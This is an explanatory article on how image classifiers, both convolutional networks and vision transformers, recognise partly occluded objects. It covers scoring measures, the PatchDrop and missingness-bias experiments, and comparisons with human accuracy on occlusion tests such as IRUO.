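# Recognition of partly hidden objects by vision models, and the tests of robustness to distribution shift

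## Image classifiers, partial occlusion and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and names the object in it from a fixed list. Since 2015 the best classifiers have made fewer errors than a trained person on the best-known test of this task. They make more errors when something partly hides the object (partial occlusion) or when the test pictures differ systematically from the training pictures (distribution shift). *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020; final version 2021) introduced four new collections of test images and is the source of several tests now in use. In one of the collections, the amount of occlusion varies from one test set to the next.

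### Training, testing and scoring

An image classifier runs an image's pixel values through a long series of arithmetic operations to produce a score for each class on its list. These operations use millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The class with the highest score is the answer. Unless the designers add a class for "none of these", the classifier cannot abstain, so one with only animals on its list will return an animal even for a picture of a bare fence.

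Training usually starts from random weights. The program computes scores for a batch of images labelled by people, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Developers then test the model on images kept out of training, because a model with enough weights can reproduce the labels of its training images and still classify new images poorly. The model's standard accuracy is its accuracy on test images that come from the same source and the same selection procedure as the training images.

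Most research on the subject uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. The name usually refers to a smaller part, used for an annual competition from 2010 onwards. Since 2012 that part has had 1,000 classes (120 of them breeds of dog), with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers collected candidate images through search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one contained a given object. They encouraged the workers to accept pictures "regardless of occlusions", so ImageNet contains partly hidden objects. They chose not to mark which objects were cut off and put the effort into more images instead, so the labels alone cannot be used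 to score models separately on objects that are hard to see.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's highest-scoring class matches the label. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a model that classifies 38 of the 50 teapot images correctly has a top-1 accuracy of 76% on teapots. The competition used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the label is missing from the model's five best guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues used it because each image carries only one label but may show several objects, as when a picture labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired the classification contest.

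When a picture can have several correct labels, such as "skirt" and "jacket", researchers often score models by mean average precision (mAP). For example, a model might rank five photographs by its score for "skirt" and place the only two that contain a skirt first and third. Precision at a given place is the share of pictures from the top of the list down to that place that contain a skirt, so it is 1 out of 1 at the first skirt and 2 out of 3 at the second. The average of the two, 0.83, is the average precision for skirts. If the average precision for jackets is 0.57, the mean over the two classes is 0.70, or an mAP of 70. This is not the percentage of answers that were right. A random ordering scores roughly the share of pictures that contain the item, so an mAP of 50 may be good for a rare garment and poor for a common one.

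### From pixels to a label

A convolutional network applies small filters, which are grids of weights, often three by three, across the whole image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The resulting map has high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps. Between some layers, pooling steps shrink the maps, for example by keeping only the largest value in each small block. After many layers, a single position in a map depends on a large part of the photograph, and some filters respond to fur or wheels. Most modern versions end by averaging each map over all positions and combining the averages into one score per class. ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network of this kind, is the usual baseline in tests of robustness.

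*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, adapted from a model for language processing. The model first cuts the image into square patches. An image of *H* by *W* pixels with patches *P* pixels wide gives *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches, so 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches makes 196. Each of these patches holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels, three colour values each), which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. It adds a learned code for the patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The model then alternates two operations, repeating the pair twelve times in the smallest version in the paper. Self-attention adds to every vector a weighted mixture drawn from all the vectors in the sequence, with weights that depend on what the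 vectors contain. A small network then processes each vector separately. By the end, the class token contains information from the whole image, and a final layer turns it into class scores.

The design of a convolutional network builds in the facts that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern keeps its meaning when it moves across the image. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all of this from examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformers, when trained on ImageNet alone, were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When trained on 14 million to 300 million images, the transformers matched or beat the convolutional networks, and the best reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. Comparisons of the two designs on occluded objects need to account for how much data each model was trained on, since a transformer's lead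 may come from the data as much as from self-attention.

### What counts as partial occlusion

An object is partially occluded when something else in the scene, called the occluder, hides part of the surface that the camera would otherwise record. Cropping, blur, self-occlusion and deleted pixels also remove information, but in different ways, so results for one of them do not necessarily hold for occlusion.

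Cropping cuts off part of an object at the edge of the picture without covering it with anything else. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had annotators compare all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with typical images of the same class and mark how they differed. The form had separate boxes for an object only partly in the frame, an object blocked by another object, and an object blocked by a person. Across 209 models, images with a partial view were among the easier ones to classify, while images with a blocking object were among the harder ones. One likely reason is that developers routinely train models on random crops, which Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found improves accuracy on partial views.

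Blur removes fine detail everywhere and leaves the rough outline, whereas an occluder removes everything in one region and leaves the rest sharp.

Self-occlusion occurs when an object hides its own far side. Solbach and Tsotsos, in *Blocks World Revisited*, measure it as the hidden surface area divided by the total surface area, which is one half for a sphere from every angle. Every solid opaque object hides part of itself, so a definition of occlusion that included self-occlusion would count every photograph of such an object as occluded. The term is therefore best kept for cases with a separate occluder.

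Deleting pixels from an object leaves holes through which the background shows, while an occluder covers part of the object. *The recognition of partially visible natural objects* (Johnson and Olshausen, 2005) compared the two conditions using coloured ovals that either covered 60% of an object or lay behind an object with 60% removed, so that the visible fragments were identical. Twelve volunteers reported that they could identify 99.1% of the intact objects, 92.0% of the occluded ones and 80.0% of the ones with holes. These are self-reports, but volunteers also did better with occluded objects, by a smaller margin, in a separate experiment that scored answers as right or wrong. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* offers an explanation. If a dog's legs are missing and nothing covers the place where they should be, their absence is evidence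 against "dog", but if a box stands there, their absence is not evidence either way. A classifier tested on images with pixels blanked out may therefore face a different problem from one tested on a dog behind a box.

Tests vary different aspects of occlusion, the simplest being the share of the object that is hidden. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) sorts photographs by whether none, up to half, or more than half of the object is hidden. The share is a crude guide to difficulty, though, because some parts identify an object better than others. Johnson and Olshausen point out that a tyre and a bumper are enough to identify a car when the rest is hidden. An equal area of plain door would reveal much less.

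Recognition also depends on the type of occluder. Many experiments use flat black or grey shapes, which are easy to paste in and measure. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* that these shapes make the task too easy for the model. A cat in front of a bus activates filters that respond to fur, so the network's scores mix evidence for the bus with evidence for something else. A blank rectangle activates few such filters. Diffuse occluders such as fences and leaves leave the object visible between many thin strips but break its outline into pieces.

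The occluder may or may not belong to one of the model's classes. Kassaw and colleagues illustrate this with three photographs from COCO, a widely used image collection, in which a cat is partly hidden by a suitcase, another cat or a boot. Suitcases are a COCO class, so a classifier that answers "suitcase" has named something in the picture, but a test that accepts only "cat" marks it wrong. When another cat is in front, "cat" is correct even if the classifier used nothing from the hidden cat. Boots are not a COCO class, so any evidence from the boot can only support a class that does not describe it.

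### Distribution shift, and why occlusion is something else

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, measure the effect of a distribution shift by comparing a model's accuracy on a standard test set with its accuracy on a second set that differs systematically from the training images. The difference between the two accuracies is the robustness gap. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both sets, but its gap is 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

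Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if the test was made by altering existing images. ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect a new ImageNet test set by the original procedure, is a natural shift. Added noise, simulated fog and heavy JPEG compression are synthetic shifts, as is pasting a cat over a bus in a photograph. With a synthetic shift, the experimenter knows exactly what changed and by how much. Natural shifts are closer to the conditions in which models are used, but lighting, background, viewpoint and the choice of objects may all change together.

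Occlusion is often a form of distribution shift. A model trained on unobstructed cars and tested on cars behind hedges faces a shift and also has less of each car to work from. But a shift can lower a model's score even when more of each object is visible. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs of clothes with a medium amount of occlusion. It scored an mAP of 77.6 on new photographs of the same sort, but only 51.5 on photographs with slight or no occlusion.

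In the opposite case, a model is trained and tested on objects with the same kind of occlusion. There is no distribution shift, but each image still contains less information. Solbach and Tsotsos studied self-occlusion in the laboratory by rendering 48 block figures from 768 directions each, training networks on 80% of the images and testing them on the rest. Accuracy in the three best networks generally fell as more of the figure was hidden, but the evidence is thin because most of the networks scored barely above chance. ImageNet is a better example. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that its training and validation images vary in similar ways and to a similar extent, including in occlusion. A vision transformer that misclassified about 16% of the validation images overall misclassified roughly a third of those in which occlusion was the main peculiarity. Some of that excess may come from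 annotation errors, since ImageNet's labels are also less reliable for the kinds of image that models tend to misclassify.

This difference affects how to interpret a robustness gap. Taori and colleagues chose natural test sets whose labels people had checked, reasoning that an ideal classifier would do about equally well on both sets, so any substantial gap is a fault in the model. That inference does not hold for occlusion. If a book covers the handle of a mug, and only the handle distinguished it from a beaker, no classifier can tell which it is from the visible part. Kassaw and colleagues therefore call a model robust to occlusion if its accuracy does not fall much faster than is unavoidable. Nobody knows how an optimal model would score, so researchers usually test people on the same pictures instead. Human accuracy shows how much is attainable at minimum, though a model might do better.

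Research therefore has to determine how much of the accuracy loss models could have avoided, and whether the steady rise in standard accuracy reduces that loss by itself. A better classifier will usually also score higher on difficult images because it is better overall. Taori and colleagues use the term "effective robustness" for accuracy under distribution shift beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts.

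## How a hidden part changes what a network computes

An occluder can cause an error by removing evidence about the part it hides, or by adding misleading evidence, since its own colours, edges and textures can raise the score of a wrong class. A classifier could in principle avoid errors from misleading evidence by identifying the occluder's pixels and disregarding them, but errors from missing evidence can be unavoidable, as when a mug's handle is hidden.

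### Missing and misleading evidence

Experimenters can separate the two causes by keeping the hidden share of the object roughly constant and changing what covers it. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* with VGG-16, a convolutional network they had trained on unobstructed objects. They tested it on photographs of vehicles partly covered by white boxes, boxes of random noise, textured boxes or cut-out objects from outside the network's classes. The network scored 98.6% without occluders. With them, its accuracy in per cent was as follows:

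| Share of the vehicle hidden | White boxes | Noise | Texture | Cut-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 96.8 | 94.9 | 96.0 | 87.9 |
| 40–60% | 89.2 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 66.3 |
| 60–80% | 50.2 | 43.8 | 45.8 | 42.7 |

When 40–60% of the target object was hidden, white boxes lowered the network's accuracy by about 9 points and cut-out objects lowered it by about 32. If the drop with white boxes measures the effect of missing evidence, the other 23 points come from what the cut-out objects added. When 60–80% was hidden, white boxes lowered accuracy by 48 points, and cut-out objects lowered it by only 7.5 more. Five volunteers still scored 98.3% at that level, so almost all of the network's loss was avoidable. The subtraction is rough because the images with cut-out objects came from a different collection, so the objects and the boxes did not hide exactly the same parts.

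In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2, a vision transformer, to distinguish 196 types of car. They then covered parts of the test images with the same kind of irregular, blob-shaped mask, filled with plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. Vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy more than smoke or grey did. Misleading evidence is therefore a problem for transformers too, even one first trained on a very large and varied set of images.

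### The path through a convolutional network

When a bus hides the lower half of a cat, first-layer filters that lie wholly over the bus respond to its edges and paint, and filters that straddle the boundary respond to a mixture of bus and cat. The mixed zone grows with depth. A 16-by-16-pixel occluder changes 18 by 18 positions in the output of a three-by-three filter, and each further layer of such filters adds one position on every side. After five layers, the occluder has changed 26 by 26 positions, about 2.6 times its own area. Pooling can also discard a filter's weak response to the cat in favor of its stronger response to the edge of the bus beside it.

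ResNet-50 ends with maps of seven by seven positions, which it averages. Since the final layer only multiplies and adds, the score of a class *c* is, apart from a constant, an average of local evidence:

*s*(*c*) = (1/49) × Σ *e*(*c*, *p*)

Here *e*(*c*, *p*) is the evidence for class *c* at position *p*, which is the sum of all map values at that position, each multiplied by its weight for the class. If the occluder changes the values at some set of positions *H*, the score changes by

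(1/49) × Σ over *H* of [*e*′(*c*, *p*) − *e*(*c*, *p*)],

where *e*′ is the evidence after the change. The subtracted term is the missing evidence and the added term is whatever the occluder contributes.

Some invented numbers show how the two terms differ in effect. If a cat supplies 10 units of evidence for "cat" at each of 20 positions, the "cat" score is 200/49, or 4.1. A neutral occluder over half of those positions reduces the score to 2.0, and "cat" still wins if every other class scores less than that. If the occluder is instead a bus that supplies 12 units for "bus" at each of the same ten positions, "bus" scores 2.4 and the network gives the wrong answer, even though just as much of the cat is visible. Because the averaging gives every position the same weight of 1/49, a network of this kind can suppress the bus only in earlier layers.

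### The path through a vision transformer

In a vision transformer, a patch that the occluder does not touch produces exactly the same starting vector as before. The occluder's influence spreads through self-attention, in which the class token receives a weighted sum of the other vectors at each layer. The weight of patch *j* is

*α*(*j*) = exp(*r*(*j*)) / Σ exp(*r*(*m*)),

where *r*(*j*) is a relevance score that the model computes from the class token and the patch's own vector, and the sum runs over all vectors in the sequence. The weights always add up to 1.

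In a toy image of four equally relevant patches, each patch has a weight of 0.25, ignoring the token's weight on itself. If plain black covers one patch and reduces its exp(*r*) to a tenth of the others', its weight falls to 0.03 and the three visible patches rise to 0.32 each. The model now relies more on the visible patches, which a fixed average cannot do. But if the occluder is a bus whose exp(*r*) is three times that of the others, the bus takes half the total weight and each visible patch drops to 0.17. Attention therefore protects the model only from occluders that it has learned to treat as irrelevant.

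Gijzen and colleagues found signs of both cases in their car classifier. They made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced its last feature layer. The maps highlighted the visible parts of the car when grey masks covered the rest, but often highlighted the occluder when it was vegetation or rubble.

### The PatchDrop experiment

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues published the best-known comparison of the two designs in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021). Their test, PatchDrop, divides each 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels wide, and sets every pixel in some of the squares to zero. They ran it on the whole ImageNet validation set. The transformers included DeiT, a family trained only on ImageNet, and the main convolutional network was ResNet-50.

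PatchDrop has three variants. The random variant removes squares at random, and its results are averages over five runs. The salient variant removes the squares that contain the most foreground information, and the non-salient variant removes those that contain the least. Both measure this information by the attention of DINO, a separate transformer that learned without labels but locates objects well. In these two variants, the stated percentage refers to DINO's measure rather than to area. Half of the foreground information may lie in a tenth of the pixels.

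With half of the squares removed at random, DeiT-S kept about 70% accuracy and ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. The two networks are almost the same size, at 22 and 23 million weights. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DeiT, reports scores of 79.8% and 76.2% for them on whole images, so DeiT-S lost about 10 points and ResNet-50 about 76. The larger DeiT-B still scored 37% with 90% of the squares removed. The transformers also did much better in the salient and non-salient variants. At the 50% setting, DeiT-B scored 75.5% in the random variant and 68.1% and 71.3% in the other two, but the caption with these figures describes those two inconsistently, so it is unclear which score belongs to which.

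Naseer and colleagues then measured how much the masking changed each network's final representation of the image. For ResNet-50, this is the feature vector just before the class scores, and for the transformers, it is the class token after the last block. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the features of the original image and those of the masked image. It is 1 if masking leaves the pattern of features unchanged and near 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

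| Network | 25% of squares dropped | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| T2T-24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

ResNet-50's description of a partly hidden image has little in common with its description of the original, even when three quarters of the image is intact. In DeiT-B, attention maps averaged over the whole validation set show that early layers draw on all regions, while later layers concentrate on the squares that remain. To test whether position codes allow the transformer to restore the missing layout, Naseer and colleagues shuffled the patches of whole images. DeiT again kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks, so they concluded that its robustness does not depend on knowing where each patch belongs. They attribute it to self-attention adapting the region each layer draws on to the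 content of the image.

### Black squares as misleading evidence

DeiT-S classified most of the same masked images correctly, so missing evidence cannot explain a fall to 0.1%. Two further tests in the same paper suggest that the black squares themselves caused it. In one, Naseer and colleagues shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-by-224 frame. No part of the object was hidden, but ResNet-50 scored 5.4% and DeiT-S scored 62.9%. Shrinking removed some detail, but both networks lost the same detail.

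The other test set random values to zero inside ResNet-50. Zeroing a quarter of the values entering the first main block reduced accuracy to 0.14%, while zeroing three quarters of the values just before the final averaging left it at 73.6%. The averaging step can evidently tolerate large gaps, although these gaps were scattered, so each map still sampled most of the image, which is easier than losing one whole region. The damage comes from zeros that later filters process as if they were part of the image.

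When Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out half of the squares in each image at random in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares resembles. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's wrong answers were mostly unrelated in meaning to its original ones, whereas a transformer's wrong answers stayed related. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or coloured noise gave similar results, so none of these fillings is neutral for this network. The white boxes that covered the vehicles probably misled VGG-16 a little too, in which case 23 points underestimates the misleading evidence.

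Part of the transformers' lead comes from their training. Touvron and colleagues trained DeiT with random erasing, which wipes out a rectangle in a quarter of the training images, and with CutMix, which pastes in a rectangle from another photograph. DeiT's training therefore included images with missing and replaced regions before it was tested with PatchDrop, while the training of the ResNet-50 in the comparison did not. Jain and colleagues removed this difference by training a ResNet-50 and a small transformer with only the same random crops and mirror flips. In most of their tests the transformer skipped the masked patches, which no convolutional network can do, but it also did far better than ResNet-50 when both received black squares, so the design matters apart from the training. They then retrained both networks with half of the squares removed from the training images. This largely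 removed the bias from ResNet-50 and changed the transformer very little.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*, obtained a similar result on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training on images with regions erased or replaced made both ResNet-50 and a small transformer more resistant to masking, and pretraining them to reconstruct masked patches helped both even more. The transformer's accuracy still fell more slowly than ResNet-50's as the masks grew.

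Newer convolutional networks lose accuracy much more slowly as squares are removed. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) repeated the random PatchDrop test with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows much of its layout and training from transformers, and Swin, a transformer of matching size and standard accuracy. The older convolutional networks in the 2021 study had lost half of their accuracy with about 10% of the squares removed and nearly all of it by 40%. ConvNeXt kept a large part of its accuracy even with more than 50% removed. Swin was slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt up to 50% and much more accurate beyond that. The 0.1% figure therefore applies to ResNet-50 with its usual training, and the advantage of attention over convolution is much smaller than that figure suggests.

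### From black squares to real occluders

PatchDrop differs from real occlusion in two ways that favour transformers. The black squares contain no competing object, and they line up with the patches into which DeiT cuts the image, so each patch is either entirely black or entirely intact. When half of the squares are blacked out, 98 of the 196 starting vectors are identical to those for the whole image.

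Naseer and colleagues tested the effect of alignment by shifting the masks slightly, so that no black square lined up exactly with a patch. The overall pattern stayed the same, but the accuracy of ViT-L, the largest transformer in the comparison, dropped markedly. They suggest that ViT-L was vulnerable because it was trained less on altered images than DeiT was. The transformers also stayed ahead of ResNet-50 when the masks were made of single random pixels, which damage nearly every patch. Alignment therefore explains some, but not most, of the transformers' advantage.

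Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, replaced squares of ImageNet photographs with squares from other photographs. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, lost much more accuracy than Swin, a vision transformer, and the difference grew with the number of replaced squares. Their heat maps suggest a possible reason. In ConvNeXt, importance spills from the object's squares into neighbouring squares from the other photograph, as one would expect from overlapping filters. This evidence is weaker than the example images suggest, because over 500 images ConvNeXt's spill was only about 2.5% above Swin's with large squares and 0.5% above it with small ones.

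They also tested the networks on more realistic occluders. The first column below gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The second is for ImageNet photographs with cut-out objects, such as drones and popcorn, pasted over 10% to 30% of the image. The third is for computer-rendered kitchen scenes with an object in front of the target, and the fourth is for real photographs of household objects behind a wooden block or a piece of cardboard. The last two columns count an answer as correct if it is among the network's top five guesses.

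| Network | ImageNet | Pasted objects | Rendered scenes | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 47.6 | 25.4 | 40.4 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 56.5 | 18.4 | 41.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.1 | 49.4 | 21.9 | 48.4 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 | 60.4 | 20.5 | 44.3 |

Swin leads ConvNeXt by 9 to 11 points on pasted objects, but on the real photographs the smaller Swin is 1.5 points ahead of its ConvNeXt counterpart and the larger one is 4.1 points behind. The photographs show only some 40 objects, each with 12 positions of the occluder, so differences of this size mean little. ConvNeXt leads in the rendered scenes, probably because it is better at recognising computer graphics in general. Ruiz and colleagues, who created those scenes, corrected for this by counting only objects that a network had recognised before the occluder appeared. Swin was slightly ahead by that measure, mostly when the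 occluder stood directly in front of the target. Transformers may have a small advantage with solid occluders, but it is far smaller than the difference between 70% and 0.1%.

Thin occluders should make recognition harder than squares of the same total area do, for transformers as well as convolutional networks. A fence of vertical wires, each two pixels wide, with one wire every 16 pixels, covers 12.5% of the image and crosses all 196 patches, whereas PatchDrop at 12.5% would leave at least 171 patches intact. Every starting vector then mixes wire and object. The attention weights apply to whole vectors, so giving a patch a low weight reduces the influence of the object as well as the wire. The model has to separate the two by other means, in the later processing of each vector.

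Thin wires in front of an object can affect every position in a convolutional network's feature map. If two-pixel-wide wires stand 12 pixels apart, each wire affects a band 12 pixels wide after five layers of three-by-three filters, so no position depends on the object alone. Thin shapes also have more edge for their area. A 64-by-64-pixel square has 256 pixels of edge, while two-pixel-wide wires covering the same area have about 4,096. These edges can activate filters that respond to contours.

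Measurements suggest that networks cannot ignore an occluder. A viewer that could should find an object easier to recognise behind a fence than behind a wall of the same area, because thin occluders rarely hide any part completely. Naseer and colleagues observed that heavy masking with very large squares tends to remove every useful feature, and that transformers and convolutional networks then both fail. With half of the image masked, however, single-pixel masks lowered accuracy more than square ones did, and Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50's bias was weaker with very large squares. Kassaw and colleagues also found large losses in photographs of objects behind fences and leaves.

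In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video*, Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers (2026) argue that even methods designed for partial occlusion fail behind foliage, because they need fairly large visible regions to extract features from. They instead estimate how a moving object shifts from frame to frame, align the frames on it and average them, which sharpens the object and blurs the leaves. In simulated foliage that hid about 90% of the object in any one frame, 84% of its pixels were visible in at least one frame of the sequence. Giving the averaged image to a standard classifier reduced its error rate by 68% at that density. The method both supplies missing evidence and weakens misleading evidence, so the improvement does not show which problem caused more of the errors.

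### Occluders in unfamiliar positions

Retraining with black squares largely solved the problem for ResNet-50, but an experiment by Kortylewski and colleagues shows that seeing some occlusion during training is not always enough. They trained VGG-16 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a mixture of whole digits and digits with an occluder in the right half of the image. They tested it with occluders in either half, hiding 20% to 40% of the digit.

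With occluders in the right half, the network scored about 97%, whether they were white, noisy or textured. With occluders in the left half, it scored 76.2% for white, 71.7% for noisy and 73.6% for textured ones. A network trained without occluders scored 78.5%, 63.0% and 69.3% on digits with occluders in any position. Training with occluders in the right half therefore helped little, if at all, with occluders in the left half.

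A second version of the network was trained with only white occluders, again only on the right. Occluders with an unfamiliar appearance (noise and texture) on the right reduced its accuracy from 97.1% to between 93% and 94%, while white occluders in an unfamiliar position, on the left, reduced it to 80.8%. When both appearance and position were unfamiliar, accuracy fell below 70%.

The result is surprising at first, since a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. One likely reason is that VGG-16 gives each position in its last maps its own weights, whereas ResNet-50 averages over positions. What VGG-16 learns about ignoring an occluder on the right therefore need not apply on the left. Another likely reason is that a network trained with the right half hidden learns to recognise digits from their left half, but never has to recognise them from their right half. The experiment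 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Kortylewski and colleagues also did not run the mirror-image version, so some of the difference may arise because the left half of a digit is more informative. That cannot explain all of it, because a part-based model they combined with the same network scored 82% to 83% on the left. Photograph collections probably have similar biases. If hedges and tables nearly always hide the lower part of an object, a network trained on those pictures gets little practice at recognising it from the lower part alone.

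## Accuracy on photographs of occluded objects, compared with people

Researchers show people the same photographs they give a classifier because a drop in accuracy under occlusion counts against the classifier only if a better observer could have avoided it. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on clear photographs and 70% on photographs of partly hidden objects, while people score 95% and 85%. The classifier trails people by 5 points on clear photographs and 15 points on occluded ones, so occlusion accounts for 10 of those 15 points.

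### How good an estimate people give

People's measured accuracy is usually lower than the best accuracy possible on the same photographs. People tire, press the wrong button and forget which categories are available, and some experiments show each picture for only a fraction of a second. Averaging over people lowers the estimate further. If one viewer in three recognises a parrot behind leaves, the picture counts as one third correct, although that viewer's success suggests that the visible feathers were enough to identify it.

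The estimate can also be too high if researchers discard unhelpful answers. In the 2019 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 25 people recruited online looked at 500 pictures of vehicles, each behind two to four pasted animals, pieces of furniture or other objects. In 77% of the pictures, these occluders hid 60–80% of the vehicle. A red box marked the vehicle, and people had unlimited time to type its name. They did not know that the answer was always an aeroplane, bicycle, bus, car or motorbike. They scored 93.3%. The best standard network, VGG-16, scored 62.6%, down from 94.7% on the same vehicles without occluders.

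However, Zhu and colleagues left out 5,359 of the 25,000 typed answers because they fitted none of the five categories or more than one, and another 300 because the images were too large for the networks. VGG-16 had to choose one of the five categories every time, so none of its answers were excluded for being unclear. If all 5,359 answers count as errors, human accuracy falls to 73%. That is too harsh, since someone who typed "vehicle" might well have picked "bus" from a list of five. Even 73% is ten points above VGG-16's accuracy, so the network missed vehicles that it could have recognised, but the published gap of 31 points is much less certain.

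High human accuracy shows that the pictures contain enough information to identify the objects, but it also leaves open whether a network could have learned to use that information from its training set. People have spent years looking at partly hidden objects, whereas the networks in this experiment trained only on photographs of unobstructed vehicles.

### The IRUO test

Kassaw and colleagues built a larger test, Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), because they thought five kinds of vehicle with pasted occluders were too narrow a basis for general conclusions. The final version of their paper appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in March 2026. The images come from OVIS, a collection of videos that labels each object as unoccluded (level 0), up to half hidden (level 1) or more than half hidden (level 2). They cropped the objects out of the video frames and dropped boats and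 vehicles, which had few unoccluded examples. That left 23 classes, including parrot, tiger, zebra and aeroplane, with about 61,400 training images and 26,400 test images.

They divided the videos so that no individual object appears in both training and test images. Otherwise a network could have recognised a particular parrot because it had trained on a neighbouring frame. The 26,400 test images show only about a thousand different objects, since the part of OVIS that they used contains about 3,500 objects and some 30% of those went into the test set.

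Kassaw and colleagues fine-tuned all the networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet, on only the unoccluded IRUO images, citing earlier work suggesting that training on occluded images does not help. The IRUO results therefore cannot separate the effect of missing evidence from that of distribution shift.

To compare models with people, Kassaw and colleagues drew eight test images per class at each occlusion level, 552 in all. They excluded blurred and very small images so that occlusion would be the main difficulty. Twenty people each classified 200 images, so about seven people saw each one. Each session was planned to last about an hour, or 18 seconds per image. A cross in the middle of the screen pointed participants towards the target. They answered a series of questions that narrowed the choice from broad categories, such as animals, to one of the 23 classes, so they did not have to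 remember the whole list.

The human score for an image is the share of its viewers who named the object correctly, and the overall score is the average over images. Before calculating it, Kassaw and colleagues compared each person's accuracy with that of others who had seen the same images. They excluded two people who did so much worse that a standard rule classed them as outliers. This is reasonable when estimating what accuracy is attainable, because a tired or confused participant's answers are poor evidence of what the pictures contain.

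The table shows percentage accuracy on these 552 images and the drops calculated from those scores. Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Observer | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Drop, 0 to 1 | Drop, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 | 8.1 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 | 6.5 | 17.4 |
| ViT-B | 67.4 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
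| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

People's accuracy fell by 14.7 points when more than half of the object was hidden. The accuracy of Swin-B with Mixup, the best of the 14 model versions compared, fell by 16.8 points, only about two points more. Swin scored 2.5 points below people at level 1 and 2.8 points below them at level 2, but with 184 images per level, each of its scores has a standard error of two to three points. The test therefore cannot show that people are better than Swin at recognising occluded objects of this kind, although they probably are, because the gap is wider at both occluded levels than for unoccluded objects.

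ResNet-50 is 21 points behind people at level 2, but it is already 19 points behind on unoccluded objects, so most of the gap is not due to occlusion. In the vehicle experiment, by contrast, VGG-16 classified nearly all of the clear images correctly, so nearly all of its deficit came from the occluders. VGG-16 trails people by 25 points at IRUO's heaviest level and by 31 points on the vehicles, but these similar gaps have largely different causes.

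The near tie between Swin and people depends partly on how Kassaw and colleagues selected the images. They set the limits for blur and size so that the best models would score about 90% on unoccluded objects. If people cope with blurred or tiny pictures better than networks do, this removed some pictures on which people would have been ahead. People may also have been at a disadvantage with closely related classes such as bird, parrot and poultry, so Kassaw and colleagues merged such classes and rescored all the answers. The gap between people and Swin changed little, so unfamiliarity with fine distinctions does not explain it.

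### A small drop from a low score

ViT-B, the original vision transformer, has by far the smallest drop in the table, smaller even than that of people. But it is also the least accurate of the five observers at levels 0 and 1, and at level 2 it is still nearly 19 points behind people. The drop is informative only alongside the starting accuracy, because a classifier that gave every image the same label would have no drop at all.

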